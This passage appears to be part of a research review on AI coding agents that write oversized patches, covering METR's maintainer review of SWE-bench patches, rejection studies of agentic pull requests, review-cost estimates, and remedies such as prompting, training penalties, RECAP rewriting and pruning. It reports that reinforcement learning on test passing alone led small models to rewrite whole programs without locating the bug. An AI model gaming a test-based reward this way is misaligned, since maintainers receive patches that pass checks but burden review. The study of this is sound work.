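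In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept the patches that benchmarks count as successes. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 agent patches and 47 gold patches from SWE-bench Verified. The agent patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

By the published counts for the five models, 265 of the 296 patches had passed the task tests. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that the maintainers reviewed as a side check. That check covered 27 issues, only one of which had a patch that the tests rejected but a maintainer would have accepted.

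METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since the gold patches were already part of their projects and AI-written code can have a recognisable style.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although other maintainers had already merged all of them. They rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about small remaining changes.

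METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it:

```text
adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68
```

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. Patches that failed the task tests counted as rejected. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches, even after allowing for how strict they were with the gold patches.

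The gap appeared in all three projects and ranged from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so much of that range could come from individual taste.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- The patch did not fix the issue properly.
- It broke other code.
- Its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

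Over-editing could appear under either of the last two reasons, but METR did not record it separately. A maintainer would have chosen code quality whether they objected to a needless rewrite or a badly named variable. The study shows that passing patches often need more work, but not how often that work involves removing something. GPT-5 had considerably more code-quality problems than the Claude models. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so newer models may do better still.

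Two of METR's choices spared reviewers much of the work that extra edits normally create. METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review, because nobody had told the agents to clean them up. It also asked the maintainers to ignore their projects' usual test requirements, so they could accept a patch without adequate tests. The results are therefore mostly about source code and provide little evidence about the burden of reading an agent's tests.

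The review was harsher than normal in another way, because the agents had a single attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas a colleague asked to shorten a function would usually submit a revised version. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic style checks and test runs. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

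METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but its report gives no figures for these times. Comparing them with the patch sizes would give the most direct evidence available of how much extra work a longer agent patch creates for a reviewer.

### Size and rejection in real projects

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in the AIDev dataset. Of 3,225 fixes, 1,497 (46.4%) were closed without being merged. They read a sample of 306 of these rejected fixes and sorted them by reason for rejection. The median size for each reason ranged from 81 to 293 changed lines, excluding cases where the agent itself had failed, often without producing any code.

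The largest fixes were those with technical problems, such as failing builds or tests. Fixes with a wrong or incomplete implementation had a median of 103 lines. Reading 103 lines at 200 an hour takes about half an hour, though a reviewer who sees that the approach is wrong can stop sooner.

The reasons for rejection that the researchers identified do not include a fix being too large or changing too much. The most common reason was inactivity, at 17.3%. But they found no clear reason for 49.3% of the rejections, and some maintainers may have closed an oversized patch without explaining why. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) also could not explain 33.1% of 353 rejections, in a study of agentic pull requests of all kinds. They attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to matters such as duplicates and inactivity.

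Abujadallah and colleagues don't compare the sizes of rejected and merged fixes, so their medians don't show whether larger fixes are rejected more often. Other research has found that they are, and an analysis cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found this for every agent it covered.

Size explains little of the outcome, though. In Yoshioka and colleagues' statistical models of 40,214 pull requests, size and commit features account for about 4% of the explanatory power for both agents and people. Attributes of the person submitting the pull request account for 76% for agents and 69% for people, largely because people who can merge their own work usually do. For Copilot's pull requests, however, size and commit features matter most, perhaps because Copilot submits them from its own account and someone else has to decide whether to merge them.

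### How closely anyone reads agentic pull requests

Extra lines add review time only if someone reads them. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agentic pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. Agentic pull requests also spend less time in review. The pull request's author was the only reviewer in 40.1% of agentic pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. One independent reviewer examined the change in 4.6% of agentic pull requests and 18.7% of human ones.

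When the person who ran the agent is also the only reviewer, the work of reviewing the extra lines falls to them. Knowing what they asked for may help them notice unrequested edits, but they may also approve the patch with barely a glance, so a short review is weak evidence that the patch was easy to review.

Other studies disagree about whether agentic pull requests get more or less attention than human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agentic pull requests generally merge faster and attract more comments on average, though most differences were negligible. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge for agentic ones. The studies cover different projects, and the time to merge includes waiting for test results, release dates and absent colleagues.

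The same study found that the amount and spread of the changes are more useful for predicting comments and time to merge than acceptance. That fits the weak effect of size on whether a patch is merged. A maintainer may eventually accept a sprawling patch but spend longer on it.

Sometimes reviewers add lines instead of removing them. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agentic pull requests and found that 56 (15.4%) had needed visible work from a reviewer. In half of these, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half the reviewer changed the code directly. The changes commonly involved missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or a project's conventions. In a project that requires tests, an agent that left them out to keep its patch small could make more work for the reviewer. Peralta and colleagues had no data on how long these changes took.

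AI-written code also changes what reviewers spend their time on. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight review activities by the time they take. For AI-written pull requests, running the code or trying it out moved up about one place, and writing feedback moved down 0.8 places. Starting a program and checking whether the bug still occurs takes about as long for a 30-line patch as for a 15-line one, so this shift probably weakens the link between patch length and review time.

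The number of patches also adds to reviewers' workload. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes at Meta have grown in number and size each year, while the share that developers review within 24 hours has fallen. Either kind of growth, or both, could cause the delay, so the figures can't isolate the effect of longer patches. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a minor or major problem, but such pull requests can be short.

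### An estimate for one bug fix

None of the work discussed here measures how review time varies with the size of agent patches. A rough estimate has to rely on the rate of 200 lines an hour from inspections of human-written code.

In SWE-bench Verified, the gold patches for fixes estimated to take an engineer between 15 minutes and an hour average 14 changed lines. At the median model's ratio of 2.33 over all files, an agent's patch for such a fix would have about 33 lines. If a reviewer spends 18 seconds on every line, the gold patch takes 4.2 minutes to read and the agent's patch takes 9.8, a difference of 5.6 minutes.

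Reviewers may well read test code faster, because a fault in a test does not directly break the product. About 60% of the lines in agents' patches are tests, which leaves 40% for everything else. If a reviewer reads tests k times as fast as other lines, the cost of the agent's patch relative to the gold patch is:

```text
relative cost = 2.33 × (0.4 + 0.6 / k)
```

The factor of 2 in the table is an assumption, because no measured value of k turned up in the research on reading rates. The ten minutes that the last two rows add for understanding the issue and running the code are also an assumption.

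| Assumption | Gold patch | Agent patch | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines at 200 an hour | 4.2 min | 9.8 min | 2.33 |
| Tests read twice as fast | 4.2 min | 6.9 min | 1.63 |
| All lines at 200 an hour, plus 10 minutes | 14.2 min | 19.8 min | 1.39 |
| Tests read twice as fast, plus 10 minutes | 14.2 min | 16.9 min | 1.19 |

The extra edits add about three to six minutes of review per patch, or 2.2 to 4.7 hours a week for a team that reviews 50 such fixes weekly. For comparison, Sadowski and colleagues found that developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code in late 2016.

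The estimate is probably too high for tests, because the gold patch leaves out the developers' own tests, which someone also had to review. If the developers wrote as many lines of tests as the agent did, there would be no difference in the time needed to read them.

The estimate of 18 seconds per line may be too low for unneeded source code. It is far too low for a change like the type check in `parse_date`. One such change could take a reviewer longer to assess than all the added tests.

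### Whether the cost rises faster than the size

The contributor guide for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, warns that "[r]eview time often increases exponentially with patch size." *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* quotes this as an anecdotal assessment, and none of the measurements here confirms it. Developers find smaller repairs easier to review when they compare two fixes for the same bug, but their preference doesn't show how quickly review effort grows with patch size.

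For small bug fixes, review effort probably grows more slowly than patch size. The reviewer has to understand the issue and try out the fix however long the patch is, and can skim some of what the agent added. Shayanfar and colleagues point out that a longer, more explicit implementation may be easier to understand than a short, complex one. They treat patch size as a way to choose which patches to inspect, not as a measure of review effort.

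Review effort could rise faster than patch size, but only for patches many times longer than the 33 lines in the estimate. According to the inspection research in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, people should stop after two hours because their concentration fades, which limits them to between 200 and 400 lines. The paper also cites a report that inspectors found 72% more errors when the pieces of code were smaller. A reviewer who wants to catch the same share of faults in a long patch may therefore need to split the work into several sessions, and would have to recall the earlier parts each time.

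Automatic reviewers may not help much with the longest patches. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests of average size merged faster when GitHub's Copilot reviewed them, but the advantage shrank as the number of added lines grew.

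## Where the extra edits come from and how they can be removed

The harness can delete an agent's leftover debugging code before anyone reads the patch. But if the agent writes the extra code as part of the fix, someone has to change the model or edit the finished patch.

### Design choices in the harness

Luo and colleagues looked for causes of the extra edits among the 28 leaderboard systems in their size survey. They classified each system by five traits, using papers, technical reports and code, and tested whether patches from one class tend to be larger than those from another. The averages below are total changed lines relative to the gold patch. The last column gives the absolute value of Cliff's delta, which measures how far apart two groups are but not which is larger.

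| Trait | Average increase by group | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | Yes +406%, no +96% | 0.21 |
| Number of tasks resolved | Top 12 systems +223%, bottom 12 +118% | 0.17 |
| Code shown to the model | Fixed window +300%, full repository +221%, dynamic selection +106%, structured selection +73% | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Prompt asks for small patches | Explicitly +209%, not at all +191%, implicitly +50% | 0.13 to 0.28 |
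| Patch format | Git diff +227%, structured format +130% | 0.02 (n.s.) |

Luo and colleagues conclude that features that make a system more capable, such as iterative refinement and broad context, are also associated with larger patches. They don't claim that these features cause the increase, and the association is weak. A delta of 0.21 means that a random patch from a system that revises repeatedly is larger than a random patch from one that doesn't about 60% of the time.

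The comparison also depends on very few systems. The group averages match the results for individual systems exactly if Luo and colleagues left out the four systems above +1,000% and put six systems in the group that revises repeatedly. Three of those six are SWE-agent with different models, and they also make up half of the fixed-window group, so both results may mostly describe SWE-agent. The other three systems that revise repeatedly still average +335%, but one of them is Refact, and more than half of its patches contain test or reproduction edits.

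How well a system selects code may affect patch size more than how much code it shows the model. Systems that select code by its structure, such as whole functions or classes, write the smallest patches. The largest patches come from systems that show a fixed window of code, not the whole repository, so "broad context" doesn't describe the results well either. The difference between these last two groups is not significant, however.

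A proper test would run the same model in the same harness with and without the rounds of revision. None of the work discussed here does that.

### Which steps write the unneeded code

Goel and colleagues traced unneeded code to steps within each agent's run instead of comparing systems. They replayed the agent's file edits on the original project and recorded which step last wrote each line. They assigned each unit to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines. Simple rules labelled some steps, such as edits that only add print statements, and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the rest. Claude Opus 5.5's labels matched the existing ones for 84.4% of a sample of 10,000 steps, but no person checked the labels.

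The table covers SWE-bench Verified and uses the leave-one-out test with the task tests.

| Purpose of the step | Code units written | Unneeded | Share of all unneeded units | Unneeded share within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 13,114 | 3,315 | 83% | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 1,512 | 438 | 11% | 29% |
| Debugging | about 410 | 154 | 4% | 37% |
| Undoing earlier changes | 150 | 79 | 2% | 53% |

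Unneeded code is spread across the types of steps almost in proportion to how much code each type produces. Steps that write the fix produce 86% of all the code, so they also produce most of the unneeded code. Code from debugging steps is more likely to be unneeded, but very little of it remains in the final patch.

In 2024, by contrast, leftover scripts made up most of SWE-agent's extra lines. Goel and colleagues expected to find the same pattern and preregistered the hypothesis that debugging would account for at least 40% of the unneeded edits. The share was 25.7% with test files included, but nearly all of those edits were regression tests that the agent had written before the fix, so the 4% for code is the better measure of leftovers.

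The attribution rule favours this result, because if an agent adds a check while debugging and later adjusts it as part of the fix, the whole unit counts as part of the fix. But counting revision steps as debugging too raised the share only to about 15%.

They also tested whether agents add unneeded code by continuing to edit after the fix is done. In 3,031 patches, the agent had kept editing after its own tests first passed. Rewinding each patch to that point reduced the number of code units only from 7,419 to 7,269, and 97.3% of the rewound patches still passed the task tests. Most of the unneeded code was already there by then, which is fairly strong evidence against late revision as the main source for recent models in Copilot CLI. The result is less informative about older systems built around repeated rounds of revision.

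### What training rewards

A model that writes unneeded code into its first version of a fix probably learned to do so in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair programs with a reward that depended only on passing the tests. The models repaired more programs as training went on, but their edits also grew, eventually changing more than 0.6 lines per line of the buggy program.

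The table shows the effect on a model with 7 billion parameters. A repair counts as small if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix. Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.

| Language | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Small repairs before | Small repairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.3% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 47.4% |
| Verilog | 57.4% | 68.4% | 36.7% | 8.5% |

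This is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison of leaderboard systems, because the same model is measured before and after training. The mechanism is also simple, since a model can earn the same reward by rewriting the whole program without finding the bug. But these are small models working on short programs, and it is unknown whether the same process shaped the large commercial models.

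### Asking for small edits

The easiest remedy is to ask the model in the prompt to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues tested this in their experiment with injected bugs by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request "Fix and complete my function." The average excess edit distance fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. For GPT-5.5 High, one of the models that over-edited most, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159.

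With the instruction, the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. On harder tasks, asking for minimal changes can lower the pass rate. When Ke and colleagues asked this of GPT-4 on Verilog programs, the share of tasks with small repairs rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

At repository level, Luo and colleagues found that systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small write patches as large as systems without that instruction, and they conclude that such prompts barely help. Their data don't establish this, because they compared different systems that happened to have different prompts, whereas Zhu and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the model fixed. The causation could even be reversed, since developers have most reason to ask for small patches when their system writes large ones.

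The groups are again small. The published averages match a group of five systems with explicit instructions, including Refact at +654%; the other four average +97%. Without the three SWE-agent entries, the systems with no instruction average +120%. The systems with implicit guidance have the smallest patches, but there seem to be only three of them, and two, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, have fixed workflows that leave no extra files regardless of the prompt.

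The effect is still likely to be weaker in repositories. An instruction to preserve existing code doesn't tell an agent to leave out new tests and documentation, which make up most of the extra lines in recent patches. An agent may also make fewer unnecessary changes to existing code to begin with when it edits files in place instead of printing whole functions.

Goel and colleagues drafted two prompts for a direct test. In one, they instructed the agent to undo failed experiments before trying the next idea, and in the other, to justify every hunk before submitting. They didn't run an agent with either prompt, partly because so little debugging code was left to remove.

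### Training models to edit less

Training could teach a model to make small edits without relying on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues compared four training methods on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using 4,141 programs with injected bugs. They tested the model on the kinds of bug it was trained on and on 20 new kinds.

| Training method | Repaired, familiar bugs | Repaired, new bugs | Excess edit distance, new bugs | Change in general coding score |
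|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preferring its smallest working repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated reference repairs learned to reverse the particular bugs in its training data. It failed on most new kinds of bug, and its tiny edit distance covers only the repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of success and small edits on new bugs. Its reward was:

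```text
reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance    if the repair passes the tests
reward = −0.2                          if it fails
```

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 receives a reward of 0.05. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 is considered a gratuitous rewrite and receives less than a failed repair. Few software teams would agree with that ranking, but training with it gave an excess of 0.050, compared with 0.189 when the reward counted only passing tests.

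The training also reduced extra edits on real Java bugs from Defects4J, where the model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 while its success rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. Zhu and colleagues got most of the benefit by training only a small set of added weights, which suggests that the model was learning a preference rather than a new skill.

The reward used by Zhu and colleagues requires a known reference repair, which most real bugs lack. Ke and colleagues avoid this by comparing a model's attempts with each other:

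```text
reward = 1 − β × s    if the repair passes the tests
reward = 0            if it fails
```

s lies between 0 and 1 and rises when a repair changes more lines than the other passing attempts at the same bug. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only when enough attempts in the group pass, so the model isn't pushed towards small edits on bugs it can't yet fix. With this reward, 81.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's Python repairs were both correct and small, compared with 47.4% when the reward ignored size, and its pass rate was slightly higher. In Verilog, the share rose from 8.5% to 68.1%, though this result may be inflated because the training and test programs come from the same collection.

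Imitation can work better when the training emphasises the code that should stay unchanged. The PAFT method from Yang and colleagues aligns each buggy program with its corrected version and gives extra weight to the tokens they share, so training penalises mistakes in copying unchanged code more than other mistakes. Training also starts with the smallest fixes and moves on to larger ones.

Compared with ordinary imitation, PAFT raised the success rate by up to 65.6% in relative terms and cut the average edit distance by up to 32.6%. Success was still rare. On Defects4J, one PAFT-trained model repaired 10.1% of the bugs on its first attempt, compared with 5.9% for AdaPatcher, an earlier method that trains on preferences between repairs. Yang and colleagues caution that the extra weighting does not explain the whole gain.

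None of these experiments trains an agent that works through a repository. Goel and colleagues suggest deleting unneeded code from recorded agent runs before models learn from them. The closest test of this idea is in the second row of the table above, where the model was trained to imitate its own smallest repairs. This approach still worked on new bugs but left twice as much excess editing as reinforcement learning did.

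### Rewriting finished patches

Luo and colleagues trained a second model to shorten the agent's patches rather than retraining the agent itself. Their system, RECAP, takes the issue, the relevant code and the agent's patch, and returns a new patch. It can rewrite code as well as delete it. In one example, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks for connection settings with a single loop.

The training data consist of 5,540 pairs of a long and a concise patch, most of them synthetic. To make the synthetic pairs, Luo and colleagues had a strong model add needless helpers, extra checks and cosmetic edits to concise gold patches. RECAP's model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the concise versions. After this stage alone, it cut too much, and the four systems in the experiment resolved an average of 276 tasks, down from 325 before any rewriting. A second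 stage trained it to prefer the gold patch to its own oversized attempts, and the average rose to 332.

A filter decides which patches the model may change. It has three modes:

- Unconditional: RECAP rewrites every patch.
- Judge-guided: a language model decides whether a patch is wrong, already concise, or long but safe to shorten. RECAP leaves concise and risky patches alone.
- Test-guided: RECAP rewrites every patch, runs the tests, and keeps the new version only if it passes.

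The first two modes need no tests. The third uses the benchmark's tests, including those the developers wrote for the fix, which usually don't exist yet in a live project. It resolved 23 to 42 more tasks per system, partly because it gives each system a second attempt and uses the grading tests to choose between the two attempts. A team could run its existing tests instead, but they would give weaker protection.

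The headline result comes from the unconditional mode, where the average size fell from +242.14% to +4.24% relative to gold patches.

| System | Size before | Size after | Working patches broken | Failed patches repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 27 of 254 | 31 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | +691% | +25% | 19 of 333 | 43 |
| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 28 of 354 | 24 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | +127% | −3% | 19 of 359 | 23 |

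SWE-agent dominates the starting average. The other three systems went from an average of +93% to −3%, which is still a large reduction.

RECAP repaired 121 failed patches but broke 93 working ones, about 7% of the total, for a net gain of 28 resolved tasks. The judge-guided mode broke 74 and left patches slightly longer, at +9.76%. The best time to apply RECAP is before any testing or review, because a team that has already checked a patch gains nothing from repairs to other patches and risks breaking its own.

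Some of the repairs, and some of the shortening, could also come from gold patches that the model memorised in its original training.

The alternatives did much worse. Atomizer, which splits mixed changes into single-purpose ones, lost 160 to 217 resolved tasks per system. AdaPatcher and the method from Ke and colleagues lost 49 to 102, partly because they wrote new patches from scratch and are weak at repairing code. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches lost 29 to 44.

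RECAP might work less well for recent agents. Gold patches exclude the developers' tests, so a model trained to imitate them probably learns to delete tests along with the extra edits. The four systems in the experiment rarely left tests in their patches, but newer agents usually do, and a maintainer may want to keep those tests.

### Asking the agent to audit its patch

Goel and colleagues tried a simpler clean-up without a specially trained model. They showed a model the issue and its own finished patch, asked it to justify every hunk, and removed the hunks it could not justify. When the original model was unavailable, they used a related one. They ran no tests during the process.

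Under the stricter check, which also compares behaviour with the gold patch, 65.7% of the code units that the models dropped were unneeded. But the audit found only 35.5% of all the unneeded units, and it broke 1.8% of the patches. Among the units that no task test depended on, the models dropped 40.5% of those that made unrequested changes and 14.7% of those whose behaviour the developers had also introduced.

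Models can therefore recognise some of their own over-editing when asked about it afterwards. They also defend most of it.

### Pruning with available tests

The leave-one-out test can clean up patches as well as grade them, but a team doesn't have the task tests when the agent finishes. Goel and colleagues instead used the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones. Their program reverts one code unit at a time and leaves it out if all of those tests still pass. It never removes the last code unit.

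Pruning removed 67.3% of the unneeded units, but only 46.3% of the units it removed were unneeded. The rest mostly implemented behaviour that neither set of tests checks. After pruning, 89.1% of the patches still resolved their task.

The agent's own tests were essential. With only the project's existing tests, precision fell to 22.0%, and 80.0% of the patches still resolved their issues. Existing tests can't reveal that part of a new fix is missing, because they were written before it.

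The results cover only 2,495 of 6,724 patches. For most of the others, the program could not find a separate command that ran the agent's tests. Of the covered patches, 1,468 had only one code unit, which the program never removes. The roughly 272 broken patches must all be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it was able to change.

### The effect on 100 patches

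The table scales the published counts to 100 patches that all resolve their task. The last column gives the counts if a team prunes only the eligible patches.

| Per 100 patches | Self-audit | Pruning, eligible patches only | Pruning, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code units at the start | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Unneeded units removed | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| Needed units removed | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| Unneeded units left | 23 | 8 | 34 |
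| Patches broken | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The self-audit removes about twice as many unneeded units as pruning across all resolved patches, and it breaks half as many patches. Pruning removes two thirds of the unneeded units in the patches it can handle, but only 37 of every 100 resolved patches are eligible, so it removes 6 of 40 unneeded units overall.

Neither method is safe enough to run unattended. On eligible patches, pruning removes 16 unneeded units but breaks 11 fixes, and the broken fixes still pass every test the team can run. A reviewer might need several minutes to assess an unneeded unit, but a fix that stops working unnoticed can do far more harm.

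Requiring both methods to agree makes the removals safer. On the 2,344 patches with results from both, 67.7% of the units that both would remove were unneeded, and 98.3% of the patches still passed the stricter check, but the combination found only 27.1% of the unneeded units. A harness could also mark these units for the reviewer instead of deleting them, so that a wrong guess adds some reading time but doesn't break a working fix.

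Pruning would not shorten a typical patch much, because it removes only code units and leaves tests and documentation alone. The self-audit covers every hunk and also removed some hunks outside the code, but Goel and colleagues grade only the code it removed.
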